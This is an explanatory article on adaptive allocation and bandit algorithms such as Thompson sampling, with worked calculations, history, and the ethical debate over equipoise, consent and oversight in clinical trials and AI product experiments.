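# Do adaptive allocation schemes protect the people an AI system learns from?

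## What adaptive allocation is and where it is used

Adaptive allocation is a way of comparing options in which earlier people's results change later people's chances of getting each option. A hospital comparing two drugs might start by giving each patient an equal chance of either drug and then, as results come in, raise the chance of getting the one that has done better so far. A company comparing two versions of a message can do the same with its users. The options are called the arms of the experiment, and the patients or users whose results it uses are its participants.

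Researchers can't find out which of two arms is better without giving some participants the worse one. Equal allocation, the standard design, assigns participants to each arm with the same probability throughout the experiment, so with two arms, half of them get the worse one, even if the results have favored the other arm for months. Adaptive allocation is meant to reduce that share. Statisticians have argued since the 1930s about how far it does so and what its drawbacks are.

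Two fields developed adaptive allocation under different names. Clinical trial researchers call it response-adaptive randomisation. The chance that the next participant gets a particular arm (the allocation probability) depends on the arms and outcomes of earlier participants. Machine learning researchers call it a bandit algorithm, after a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who has to learn what each machine pays while playing for money. Exploration means giving people an arm that does not currently look best in order to learn about it. The two terms differ slightly in scope. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, use the trials term only for rules that give every arm some chance of selection, whereas some bandit algorithms choose the next arm without any randomness.

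The fields also measure performance differently. Bandit researchers measure regret, the total outcome lost compared with giving everyone the best arm from the start. Suppose one arm works for 35% of people and the other for 25%. Each person on the worse arm adds 0.1 to the expected regret, so splitting 200 people equally between the arms loses ten successes on average.

Trial statisticians look first at what the experiment can establish. Power is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size that really exists. For the same 35% and 25%, Robertson and colleagues put the requirement at 654 participants for 80% power under equal allocation; a trial of 200 would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Type I error is declaring a difference when there is none, and trials meant to settle a question usually hold its probability below 5% or 2.5%. Behind both lies the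 variance of the estimated difference, a measure of how much the estimate would jump about if someone ran the experiment again and again. With yes/no outcomes and group sizes fixed in advance, it is

p₁(1 − p₁)/N₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/N₀,

where the p's are the success rates and the N's the numbers of people on each arm. A thinly filled arm dominates the sum. With 100 people on each arm, the typical error in the estimated difference (the square root of the variance) is 6.4 percentage points. With 160 on the better arm and 40 on the worse, it is 7.8. Robertson and colleagues remark that trial papers report benefit to patients less often than they report power and error rates, which is odd, since benefit to patients is the usual reason for adapting in the first place.

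### Thompson sampling by hand

Thompson sampling chooses each arm with a probability equal to the chance, on current evidence, that it is the best one. The arithmetic is short when outcomes are yes or no.

Before there is any data, arms A and B each have a uniform prior, written Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Each success on an arm adds one to its first number, and each failure adds one to its second. If A has had three successes and one failure, and B has had one success and three failures, then A has Beta(4, 2) and B has Beta(2, 4). Each pair of numbers describes a curve that shows how plausible each success rate now is for that arm.

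The last step is to calculate the probability that A's true rate is higher than B's. The curve for A has height 20p³(1 − p) at success rate p. The probability that B's rate lies below p is 1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴. Multiplying these and integrating over p from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1/42 − 5/63 = 113/126, or about 0.90. The ninth participant therefore gets A with probability 0.90 and B with probability 0.10, and either result, success or failure, changes the probabilities for the tenth.

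| Results so far | Arm A | Arm B | Chance that the next participant gets A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| One success on A | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.67 |
| One success on A, one failure on B | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 0.83 |
| A: 3 of 4 succeed; B: 1 of 4 | Beta(4, 2) | Beta(2, 4) | 0.90 |
| The same, then a success on A | Beta(5, 2) | Beta(2, 4) | 0.93 |
| The same, but then a failure on A | Beta(4, 3) | Beta(2, 4) | 0.82 |

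The results of two participants are enough to move the allocation from even to five in six, which is little evidence for so large a shift. The eight results behind the 0.90 are not strong evidence either. If both arms had a true success rate of 50%, one would still lead by two or more successes in 29% of experiments with four participants per arm.

Trial designers know this and restrict the rule. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, reviewed 65 trials that planned to adapt, 54 of them with Bayesian rules, which include Thompson sampling. Fifty-seven of the 65 began with a burn-in, a period of fixed allocation that typically took up a fifth of the planned participants where its length was known. About half restricted the allocation afterwards, most often by fixing the control arm's share. A few set a floor or ceiling for each arm,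 which machine learning calls clipping; limits of 0.1 and 0.9 would turn the 0.93 in the table into 0.90. Designers can also moderate the rule itself, for example by raising each arm's probability to a power c and rescaling, a version that Robertson and colleagues describe. Setting c to 0 gives equal allocation, 1 gives Thompson sampling, and one half would turn the 0.90 into 0.75.

Software draws random samples instead of computing the integral. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that draws one random success rate from each arm's Beta curve and serves the arm with the highest draw. Over many requests, this produces the same probabilities as the calculation above.

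### A short history

Thompson proposed the rule in 1933, with medical treatments in mind, and Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in the preprint of their review, think it was the first adaptive trial design proposed. Robbins in 1952 and Zelen in 1969 suggested the simpler play-the-winner rule, which gives the next patient the same treatment after a success and the other one after a failure. Wei and Durham added randomisation to it in 1978. After ECMO, a bitterly disputed 1985 trial in critically ill babies, the method almost disappeared from medicine. Wilson and colleagues found no adaptive trial between that one and 2003, although Robertson and colleagues know of at least one exception, a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine. The method returned in cancer trials such as BATTLE and I-SPY 2, and in REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial that added COVID-19 when the pandemic arrived. A critical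 article by Korn and Freidlin revived the dispute in 2011, and Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A historical note*, still call the method controversial. Regulators have nonetheless accepted evidence from such designs. Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), introducing a journal's special collection on the subject, cite the approvals of lemborexant for insomnia and lecanemab for early Alzheimer's disease. Machine learning practitioners, meanwhile, adopted Thompson sampling on a large scale and with much less debate.

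### Where AI systems allocate adaptively

The Google system is among the best-documented recent uses. Many makers upload short videos without choosing a cover image, and the platform used to show a frame from the middle. The new system extracts a few candidate frames from each video and treats each frame as an arm, running a separate small bandit for each of billions of videos. It counts a qualifying visit or continued watching as a success and a skip as a failure.

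Han and colleagues first tried it on a small share of users, with uniform priors as in the worked example, against a control group who saw the old middle frame. The rate of "satisfied" clicks, a company measure that also includes watch time and reactions such as likes, rose by 1.72%. They also tested showing the candidate frames at random, which is equal allocation, and the same measure fell by 0.86%. In this case, exploring the candidates equally left viewers worse off than keeping the old frame. After the launch, the team replaced the uniform priors with ones based on an image-quality score, so that a promising frame starts out as if it already had some successes. Together with a change that gave recent behaviour more weight, this added a further 0.11%, mostly on new uploads.

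Adaptive allocation is also used for offers, as in a Netflix prepaid-card experiment that allocated about 125,000 visitors over two months (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026, *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*). *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) recommends learning when each user is receptive to messages with contextual bandits, which use facts about the person or situation to choose the arm. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, list digital health, public policy and online education among other fields that now use bandits.

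Adaptive allocation for language models uses new kinds of arm, though the published work on this is mostly proposals and benchmark tests. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025) uses different language models as the arms, and the outcome is whether the user declares the answer satisfactory. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) uses different ways of rewriting a user's question before a model answers it, with the aim of reducing fabricated answers.

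People often confuse three practices that affect participants differently. An A/B test divides users between versions in shares that stay fixed until the test ends. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses a large A/B test from Netflix in 2025. Over 60 days, 8,559,252 subscribers had either the current recommendation system or the one from before the test began. Interim results did not move anyone between the two systems. A bandit starts with a similar set of versions but lets the shares change as results come in. Many firms prefer to keep the shares fixed. Lin and colleagues report that data scientists often worry about bias from shifting probabilities and stay with equal allocation.

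Training a model on user feedback differs from allocating people among fixed options because it changes the product itself. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a YouTube recommender, published in 2019, that engineers retrained continuously on logs of viewers' behaviour that were less than a day old. Such a system has no short list of fixed arms with success rates to estimate, so there is no simple way to count how many people got the worse arm.

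These practices can also be nested inside one another. Google used an A/B test to find out whether its bandit was worth using. YouTube's engineers set aside 5% of traffic for a partly random policy, and training on the resulting data raised watch time by 0.07%. A fixed split between two user groups can contain a bandit that keeps reassigning people, so anyone judging a scheme has to check at which level the allocation adapts.

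### How a deployed system differs from a trial

A bandit and an adaptive trial can use identical statistics, but they usually run under different conditions, including scale and speed. The trials whose results Wilson and colleagues collected had a median of about 245 participants and a maximum of 4,997. The median wait for a participant's main outcome was 56 days, so a trial may enrol many people before the first participant's outcome is known. Google's system receives feedback in near real time, but with some lag. Han and colleagues chose Thompson sampling partly because of that lag, since a rule without randomness would show every simultaneous viewer the same frame until the logs were updated. Trials randomise for a different reason, which is to keep the groups comparable and guard against bias in who gets which treatment.

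Trial participants ordinarily give informed consent to research, whereas users of a product usually encounter experiments as part of the service. Han and colleagues explain how they assigned users and what they measured, but do not mention consent or ethics review. Employers can also run experiments as part of their ordinary activities. Lin and colleagues reuse data from an organisation that randomly assigned 1,370 interns to different forms of online contact in 2020, with a fixed share in each. The organisation did this as part of its internship programme, "without a separate research consent process".

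Outsiders also oversee trials. An ethics committee reviews the protocol, which has to state the allocation rule and its limits beforehand, and regulators may inspect the records. Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues cite a consultation draft of international guidance specific to adaptive designs. But three quarters of the trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed did not clearly describe how interim results were kept confidential, and fewer than half clearly identified who made the interim decisions. Outsiders can still notice such gaps because a trial's protocol is public, whereas a company normally keeps any comparable document for a product experiment internal.

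Clinical trials also differ from some company systems in that they end. Investigators stop a trial at a planned size or under a stopping rule, then report a result for doctors to act on. Some company experiments end too, as the Netflix card test did after two months, but Google's bandit became a permanent feature, and Google never has to declare a winner. An operator in that position may care a great deal about regret and little about power or type I error, which partly explains why the two fields came to view the same rule so differently.

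The biostatisticians' objections apply whether the participants are patients or users. The first is bias. An arm that does badly early on by chance gets fewer participants afterwards, so later results have less chance to correct the mistake, and the arm's estimated success rate tends to be too low. Adapting can also inflate the variance, because it leaves few people on one arm and because the allocation depends on chance results. Finally, if there is drift, meaning that the outcomes or the people taking part change over time for reasons unrelated to the arms, a shifting allocation can make that change look like a difference between the arms.

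## Decide who is to be protected and from what

Bias, inflated variance and drift limit what an operator can learn from an experiment. The case for adapting is that it protects participants, but its advocates don't all agree on what protection means. A scheme can do well by one definition and badly by another, so a designer has to choose a definition and a matching measure before comparing designs.

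| What protection could mean | Measure |
|---|---|
| A better average outcome for the people enrolled | Expected number of successes |
| A better chance for each person on entry | Probability of getting the best arm (averaged over everyone, the expected share on the best arm) |
| Less risk of a very bad allocation | Probability of imbalance in the wrong direction |
| Fairness between early and late arrivals | Gap between the first and last participants' chances of getting the best arm |
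| Benefit to people who come after | Probability that the experiment identifies the best arm |

Imbalance in the wrong direction means that clearly more participants end up on the worse arm than on the better one. The designer has to define "clearly more" beforehand, for instance as a margin of a tenth of all participants.

With two arms, expected successes and the share of participants on the best arm are equivalent measures. If the worse arm succeeds at rate p and the better one at p + d, then N participants with a share s on the better arm produce N(p + sd) successes on average. With three or more arms, the two measures can rank schemes differently. A scheme that moves most people to the second-best arm has a low share on the best one, but if the top two arms have similar success rates, those people succeed almost as often as they would on the best arm.

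The average can also hide a serious risk. Suppose a trial has 100 participants and two arms, with success rates of 35% and 25%, and compare two invented schemes. The cautious scheme always puts 60 people on the better arm. The bold scheme puts 90 there in four runs out of five, but only 10 in the fifth. On average, the cautious scheme produces 31 successes and the bold one 32.4, against 30 for equal allocation. But in one run out of five, the bold scheme leaves 90 people on the worse arm and yields about 26 successes. Someone running a single trial in seriously ill patients might reasonably refuse it despite its higher average.

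People who come after the experiment need it to find the right arm, and that can conflict directly with the interests of those inside it. With success rates of 95% and 80%, the fixed split that estimates the difference most precisely puts about 65% of participants on the worse arm, because results vary more there. (At 35% and 25%, the most precise split is nearly even.)

In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Berry (2025), a statistician whose consulting firm designs adaptive trials, holds that treating a trial patient well matters as much as treating a later patient well. The aim is then to maximise treatment successes across the "patient horizon", everyone who has the disease now or will have it later. On this view, the right design depends on how common the disease is. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, so a large randomised trial may be close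 to the best policy. Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder, affects fewer than 50 newborns a year there, so Berry would give a new therapy to every available patient until the death rate showed that it was no improvement.

### Does adapting reduce the burden on participants?

Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, find that adaptive allocation lacks its supposed ethical advantage in two-arm trials and early-phase research. Advocates had argued that it limits participants' exposure to inferior care. Hey and Kimmelman regard equal allocation as the most efficient scheme.

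Efficiency matters ethically because an inefficient trial needs more people. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, points out that an adaptive trial can put a smaller share of participants on the worse arm but a larger number. The 654-person trial described earlier splits participants equally, so 327 are on the worse arm. A scheme that cut that share to 40% would still put more people on the worse arm if it needed more than 817 participants, a quarter more than the equal design. It would also put more people on the better arm, but Sim argues that this counts in its favour only for someone willing to trade one person's harm against another's benefit.

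The head count needs some care, though, because whether the trial harmed the extra participants depends on the treatment they would have received outside it. That treatment might have been the one that turns out to be worse.

*Clinical Trials* published several commentaries on the 2015 article, not all of which defended the method. According to Sim, Berry answered that when a trial has both safety and efficacy aims, a 4:1 ratio can need fewer participants than 1:1. Sim replies, correctly, that this supports an unequal ratio but gives no reason to keep changing it. Sim also cites Lee's commentary for the objection that fixed allocation ignores information relevant to participants' welfare. Buyse warned that the allocation can conflict with the trial's final conclusion, and Joffe and Ellenberg raised the issue of participant numbers.

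*The Relative Ethicalness of Clinical Trial Designs*, a forum post, argues that choosing equal allocation is unethical when another design would give participants more benefit and the trial more power, unless practical obstacles rule that design out. This test is hard to object to if the comparison is honest, because nobody loses by it. But it applies to few real choices, because most designs do better on one measure by doing worse on another.

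So Hey and Kimmelman's objection depends on how many extra participants a particular scheme needs. London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, defends adaptation on ethical grounds but accepts that it appears to be less efficient in two-arm trials. London sees better prospects in trials with several arms, a shared control group and quick results, which the two-arm part of Hey and Kimmelman's 2015 critique doesn't cover.

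### Do early results end equipoise?

A doctor who assigns a patient's treatment at random needs a justification. The standard one is equipoise, meaning uncertainty or expert disagreement about which treatment is better. Charles Fried, who introduced the idea in 1974, meant the individual investigator's uncertainty. In 1987 Benjamin Freedman proposed "clinical equipoise," which exists when the community of informed clinicians honestly disagrees, even if each clinician has a firm preference. Ethics committees often invoke the term without agreeing on its meaning, according to Brian Dewar, a research coordinator quoted in Relias Media's *Variation in Ethical Justification of Randomized Clinical Trials*.

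This justification is weaker for adaptive allocation because the scheme acts on early results. Scott Saxman, a clinical researcher whose objections both Sim and London discuss, argues that equipoise ends as soon as the first results tilt the allocation. From then on, researchers knowingly give some people a treatment that the results so far suggest is inferior.

Sim builds on this to argue that the case for adaptive allocation is inconsistent. If the results are strong enough to make it wrong to give patients an even chance of arm B, it is unclear why giving them a smaller chance would be right. Sim quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who held that a doctor who puts the patient first must give the next patient A "with certainty". The same reasoning would move people already on B to A where that is medically possible. Advocates must also explain, without picking an arbitrary number, how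 much evidence justifies leaning towards A and how much more justifies stopping the trial.

One answer is that most participants now get the better arm. Sim replies that this departs from advocates' usual argument. The statisticians Lellouch and Schwartz distinguished individual ethics, which seeks the most benefit for each patient at the moment of treatment, from collective ethics, which seeks the most benefit for the group. Advocates often say that adaptation serves individual ethics, but the claim that most participants do better appeals to collective ethics.

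Defenders of adaptive allocation also point out that fixed allocation looks worse by the same standard. Daryl Pullman, a bioethicist, and Xikui Wang, a statistician, note that the last person to enter a fixed trial has a 50% chance of getting the better treatment, while the first patient treated after it ends has a much higher chance. Berry criticizes investigators who avoid the problem by not looking at the results: "Blinding oneself to avoid information that may have ethical implications is itself unethical!" Sim replies, in defense of fixed trials, that accumulating results are not yet convincing evidence, and that a planned interim analysis can stop the trial once they are.

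That reply also supports adaptive trials. If early results are too weak to show that anyone is getting an inferior treatment, then researchers running an adaptive trial do not knowingly give anyone one either, and they can assign more patients to A as a hedge. Sim's argument defeats the claim that adapting gives each patient what a devoted doctor would choose, but not the more modest claim that adapting reduces the expected loss across the group, which is a matter for calculation.

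London judges each arm of a trial by whether at least one informed expert community would still recommend it, not by the beliefs of a single doctor, which shift with every result. Suppose that some experts would give a certain patient A, others B and others C. Each treatment is then acceptable care for that patient, who might have seen any of those experts. If it is permissible to give someone B with certainty, London argues, it cannot be wrong to give B with a probability of 0.5 or 0.2. A treatment that no informed expert community would recommend may not be in the trial at any probability.

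London treats the allocation probabilities in an adaptive trial as a model of how expert opinion shifts. As evidence builds up for A, some experts who preferred B change their minds and others hold out, so a patient in an ideal health system would become less likely to meet a doctor who prescribes B. If the trial ended at the first sign of a difference, doctors who still believed in B would go on prescribing it to patients, and nobody would be collecting reliable evidence.

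London considers the objection that the shifting probabilities express the opinion of the medical community as a whole, which would again amount to a single doctor with a preference. London replies that none of the actual experts is obliged to adopt this collective opinion. Averaging experts' probabilities can even produce absurd results, such as making the choice of treatment in New York depend on the temperature in Beijing, which every expert considers irrelevant. London concedes that nobody has a settled account of when a minority stops being reasonable, and notes that every version of equipoise has this problem.

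The argument shows that an uneven allocation can be compatible with equipoise, but it gives much weaker support to the rules people use in practice. In the worked example, Thompson sampling reached an allocation probability of 0.83 after only two results, and no community of specialists would change its practice that quickly. London wants the design to represent sceptical experts as well as enthusiasts, which would call for stronger priors, a burn-in or a moderated rule. Even then, showing that an allocation probability of 0.9 is permissible does not show that it benefits participants.

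### Order of arrival

Later participants benefit from the information that earlier ones supply. Berry's smallest example has four patients and two arms with uniform priors, and each result is known before the next patient arrives. The best rule is to switch arms for the second patient if the first arm fails, and otherwise to stay with it. Any scheme that ignored the results would give each patient a 0.50 chance of success. Under the best rule, the chances are 0.50, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.61 in order of arrival (Berry prints 0.56 and 0.58 for the last two patients, but the arithmetic gives the higher figures). These gains are on the high side because, under uniform priors, the two arms' success rates differ by 33 percentage points on average.

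Saxman objects that early patients carry more of the burden than otherwise identical later ones. But in Berry's example, the first patient does no worse than under equal allocation, and the other three do better. Making everyone's chances equal would mean taking that gain away from them. Someone who values equal treatment for its own sake may still object that the first patient doesn't share in the benefit.

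Sim separates two views of procedural fairness. If a fair procedure is enough, adaptation is acceptable, since every participant gets the allocation that the evidence supports at the time. If the resulting distribution also has to be fair, the gap between earlier and later participants needs its own justification. Christopher Palmer, a defender of adaptive designs, suggests that treating tomorrow's patients better than today's is simply medical progress. Sim answers that investigators choose a trial's allocation rule and have to justify its effects, whereas nobody decides when patients fall ill. Letting people choose when to enrol would not help much either, because somebody has to go first and the sickest patients often can't wait.

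Participants who join late can also have a complaint. By the end of a trial, the evidence against one arm may be strong, yet clipping at 0.1 would still assign one in ten of the last participants to it. A designer who clips to improve precision therefore also needs a rule for dropping an arm.

### Consent and the therapeutic misconception

The therapeutic misconception is a study participant's belief that their treatment will be based on their own medical needs, when in fact it is set by the study's protocol. In *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to a study, about forty years earlier, of people in a randomised trial of a psychiatric drug. Participants could describe randomisation in the abstract, but when the researchers asked one of them how the treatment would be chosen, the participant answered, "I hope it isn't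 by chance". In a related error, therapeutic misestimation, people understand that they are in a study but overestimate the likely benefit or underestimate the risk.

Meurer and colleagues suggested in 2012 that adaptive allocation narrows the gap between what participants believe and what happens to them, since later participants do have a better chance of getting the superior arm. Sim thinks it makes the misconception worse. The allocation responds to results in the whole group, but a participant who hears that "the trial learns which treatment works" may think it learns what works for them. People assigned to the favoured arm may also take its provisional lead as proof that it is better. Both effects are plausible, but Sim acknowledges that clear empirical evidence may be lacking. Trial teams could find out by asking participants how they think their treatment will be chosen, both before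 and after explaining the allocation to them.

Keeping consent up to date is harder. Sim argues that results persuasive enough to change the allocation are persuasive enough to share with participants, including those already enrolled. But people who learn that they are on the disfavoured arm may drop out, and telling everyone the current odds would reveal interim results that trials normally keep confidential. In *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, Kimmelman (2026) proposes that trials running two phases together ask participants for fresh consent when the evidence crosses a threshold set in advance. An adaptive trial could also ask for consent to the allocation rule and its limits, telling each person that the chance of either treatment will stay between, say, 10% and 90%. That statement would remain true throughout the trial without revealing interim results.

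### The 2026 exchange

The argument resumed in *Clinical Trials* in August 2026, when Baas, Pin and colleagues published *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, which reports the outcome of a workshop in Cambridge. The 113 participants included statisticians, ethicists, regulators and patients. Baas, Pin and colleagues want trial teams to justify each design by three values: producing useful evidence, avoiding unnecessary harm and burden to participants, and using scarce resources carefully.

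The article defines adaptive designs broadly, to include any change that the protocol specifies in advance and the trial's own data trigger, such as stopping early, dropping an arm or enlarging the sample. Its main worked case is a trial that turns out to be too small because its planners underestimated how much results vary. Recalculating the sample size midway can rescue such a trial, but that doesn't justify moving participants towards the leading arm. The article says little about response-adaptive randomisation beyond one example, a tuberculosis trial called endTB. It also concedes that strong time trends can be a reason to avoid adapting, and that complex designs put heavy demands on poorly funded health systems.

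In *Rejoinder*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) respond to commentaries by Colin Begg, Stephen Senn and Janet Wittes. They quote Begg as calling response-adaptive randomisation "explicitly unethical", and attribute his view to the assumption that equipoise means perfect 50/50 uncertainty across the medical community. Their counterexample is a treatment favoured by 40% of experts. If those experts may always give it to their own patients, they argue, then surely a trial may give it with some probability. This is a short version of an earlier argument by London, who co-wrote the rejoinder.

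It works against anyone who holds the 50/50 view, but 40% is an easy case. The disagreement is sharper late in a trial, when the evidence has turned against an arm and only a few experts still recommend it. The rejoinder's test is whether "even a reasonable minority of experts" would recommend the treatment, and in these cases someone has to judge which minorities are reasonable.

Begg also called the contrast with fixed designs a straw man, because so many trials already have planned interim analyses at which they can stop. Baas and colleagues reply by citing two reviews. One, from 2016, found 74 such designs among 54,752 registered trials. The other found that 576 of 1,772 trials published in leading journals before 2005 used interim analyses or a monitoring committee. Those counts are old, and they don't weaken Begg's point, because adaptive allocation should be compared with fixed allocation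 that can stop early, however many trials use it.

Senn and Wittes disagreed largely about terms and oversight. Senn separates designs that change the allocation ratio from those that do not, the distinction that matters most for participants' chances. Wittes would reserve "adaptive" for designs that revise the statistical assumptions behind the trial, and worries about the load on data monitoring boards, the independent committees that review results while a trial is running. Baas and colleagues answer that these boards should monitor safety and check that the planned rule runs properly. They should override the rule only for a clear safety reason, because improvised changes can ruin the statistics.

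The supporters do not fully agree with each other. Kimmelman co-wrote the 2015 critique and the August article, but not the rejoinder. In September, Kimmelman argued that waiting for a roughly even split of expert opinion before starting a trial helps to get the most information from each patient. According to the rejoinder, equipoise "does not require an equal distribution of anything". These positions are compatible if an even split is the best time to start a trial but an uneven split is also acceptable. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, doubt that equipoise can be relied on so heavily in these newer designs and would use other ethical tools alongside it.

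### Products without enrolment or a monitoring board

In AI research, Bird and colleagues published a 2016 workshop paper on the social and ethical implications of "autonomous experimentation", in which a system decides for itself what to try on people. Raji and Dobbe (2024) cite it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* when comparing the risks of exploration with those of releasing an untested system. Their main example is an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was not running a bandit, but the case shows that an experiment can harm people who don't use the system, and none of the measures in the table above would count them.

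London's version of equipoise carries over to product experiments better than Fried's. A product team can rarely point to a community of specialists who disagree about a thumbnail or a prompt, but it can ask whether an informed person who cared only about this user's interests might choose each arm. Two plausible ways of explaining a medical test result would both pass. If the team kept a version it believed to be less accurate because it was cheaper to run, that version would fail, even if its allocation probability were low.

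Consent standards from clinical trials are hard to apply to AI products. Sim worries that trial participants will misunderstand a complicated explanation, but users of a product may get no explanation. They can't decline or put off joining. If they don't know that a scheme is allocating them to versions, they may well assume that an assistant is giving them the best answer it can, when they are getting the version that the scheme is due to explore. That resembles the therapeutic misconception, except that nobody has tried to correct it. The misunderstanding may not matter much when the versions differ only trivially. When users rely on the answer for their health, money or safety, the trial standards give a reason to tell them about the experiment and to offer a version outside it.

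The justification for imposing a burden also changes. Trial participants accept some risk to advance medical knowledge, and the results normally reach doctors everywhere. What a company learns from its users may stay inside the company. Later users of the same product can still benefit, but the operator has to show that they do with evidence other than a rise in clicks or revenue.

A product team doesn't automatically have an equivalent of a monitoring board, and appointing someone to watch is only part of the remedy. At Uber, managers could review how the vehicles' operators behaved, but "they rarely did so", as Raji and Dobbe report from the official crash investigation. A product team needs a named person who has the authority to stop the scheme, sees data on harm as well as on the outcome that drives the allocation, and is required to check both at set times.

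### Protected compared with what?

Most of the debate about trials compares adaptive allocation with equal allocation. Users of a product could reasonably compare it with no experiment at all, and adaptive allocation can be better for them in one comparison and worse in the other. Suppose a company tries a new version alongside the current one on a total of 200 users. One version succeeds 35% of the time and the other 25%, and adapting gets 140 of the users onto the better version.

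| What happens to the 200 users | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| No experiment, and the current version is the better one | 70 |
| Adaptive allocation | 64 |
| Equal allocation | 60 |
| No experiment, and the current version is the worse one | 50 |

Adapting produces four more successes than equal allocation, whichever version is better. Compared with leaving everyone alone, it produces 14 more successes if the new version is better and six fewer if it is worse. On these figures, the users come out ahead on average only if the new version had more than a 30% chance of being better, compared with 50% under equal allocation. Adapting can therefore make it fair to try a less promising idea on people, but it doesn't make every experiment good for the people in it.

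In Google's thumbnail test, the bandit did about 1.7% better on satisfied clicks than no experiment (the old middle frame) and about 2.6% better than equal allocation (candidate frames shown at random). A company that quoted only the second figure would be taking credit for avoiding a loss it had no need to impose.

The third comparison, which is behind Begg's complaint, is with an equal split that stops as soon as the evidence is good enough and then gives everyone the winner. A product team can make that switch within hours, so its adaptive scheme has to beat a short, equal test followed by a full release. Before launch, the team should write down which alternative it is comparing its scheme with, which users it is counting, and how large a chance it will accept that more of them will get the worse version than the better one.

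## Estimate the gain to participants in a two-arm test

A designer can work out the largest possible gain before choosing an allocation rule. If the two arms have success rates of p and p + d, allocating n participants equally produces n(p + d/2) successes on average, and giving everyone the better arm would produce n(p + d). No rule can therefore beat equal allocation by more than nd/2 successes on average.

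With success rates of 25% and 35%, the maximum gain is 10 extra successes among 200 participants and about 33 among 654. This maximum depends only on the number of participants and the difference between the arms, so a team that has no idea how large the difference might be can't estimate the gain from adapting.

### How much of the ceiling a real rule reaches

Robertson and colleagues simulated this case 10,000 times for each of a dozen allocation schemes, six of which are in the table. They left out early stopping so that only the allocation would affect the results. A coin toss decides each participant's arm separately, whereas blocked allocation fixes the numbers, for instance by giving each arm to four people in every eight. The tempered schemes are milder versions of Thompson sampling, explained below. The standard deviation, in brackets, measures how much the number of successes varies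 from run to run. The margin for a clear imbalance is a tenth of all participants.

| Scheme | Successes among 200 | Clear imbalance in the wrong direction | Successes among 654 | Clear imbalance in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, by coin toss | 60 (6.4) | 6.9% | 196 (11.7) | 0.5% |
| Equal, in blocks | 60 (6.4) | 0% | 196 (11.6) | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 (8.5) | 13.7% | 220 (17.0) | 4.2% |
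| Tempered, c = 1/2 | 64 (7.5) | 8.5% | 215 (14.2) | 1.1% |
| Tempered, c rising to 1/2 | 63 (6.8) | 3.8% | 210 (13.0) | 1.0% |
| Perfect knowledge | 70 (6.7) | 0% | 229 (12.2) | 0% |

Thompson sampling reaches about half of the ceiling with 200 participants and a little over 70% with 654. The share grows because most of the assignments to the worse arm come early. The method does not depend on the planned size of the trial, so the first 200 people in a large trial fare the same as they would in a small one. About 53 of them (26%) get the worse arm, compared with about 44 (10%) of the next 454.

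Adding participants helps only to the extent that it makes the arms easier to tell apart. With 100 people on each arm, a true difference of 10 points is only 1.6 times the typical error in the estimated difference. With 327 on each arm, it is 2.8 times the error. Robertson and colleagues also ran the 200-person trial with success rates of 25% and 45%, a difference 3.0 times the typical error under equal allocation. Equal allocation then gives 70 successes, Thompson sampling 85 and perfect knowledge 90. Doubling the difference tripled the gain from Thompson sampling, from 5 successes to 15, because the largest possible gain doubled from 10 to 20 and Thompson sampling achieved three quarters of it instead of half.

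Tests of software products often have far more participants than a trial but much smaller differences between versions. If 100,000 users each see one of two versions, which satisfy 5.0% and 5.1% of users, the ceiling is 50 extra satisfied users. The difference is about 0.7 times the typical error of an equal split, so Thompson sampling would probably reach less than half of the ceiling, or fewer than 25 people in 100,000. With ten million users, the ceiling is 5,000 and the difference is seven times the error, so Thompson sampling could reach most of the ceiling.

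The gain is also small compared with the ordinary variation between trials. If two hospitals each ran the 200-person trial with success rates of 25% and 35% in the two arms, one using Thompson sampling and the other equal allocation, the adaptive trial would have more successes only about two times in three.

### How often the worse arm ends up ahead

Thompson sampling is twice as likely as coin tossing to end in a clear imbalance in the wrong direction (13.7% against 6.9%), and its worst runs are also more unbalanced. In the worst 2.5% of runs, at least 191 of the 200 participants get the worse arm under Thompson sampling, compared with at least 114 under coin tossing. Such a Thompson sampling run loses about nine successes compared with an equal split, almost as many as giving everyone the better arm would gain. Even with 654 participants, at least 505 get the worse arm in the worst 2.5%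 of Thompson sampling runs.

A few unlucky results can start such a run. An arm with a true success rate of 35% will fail three times in a row 27% of the time. Suppose this happens to the better arm in its first three uses, while the other arm has a long record of 25% success. With a uniform prior, the better arm now has the distribution Beta(1, 4), and Thompson sampling assigns the next participant to it with probability 0.32, so it will soon be used again. With a Beta(0.25, 0.75) prior, which carries half as much weight, the probability is only 0.07, and on average 14 people arrive before the rule tries the better arm again.

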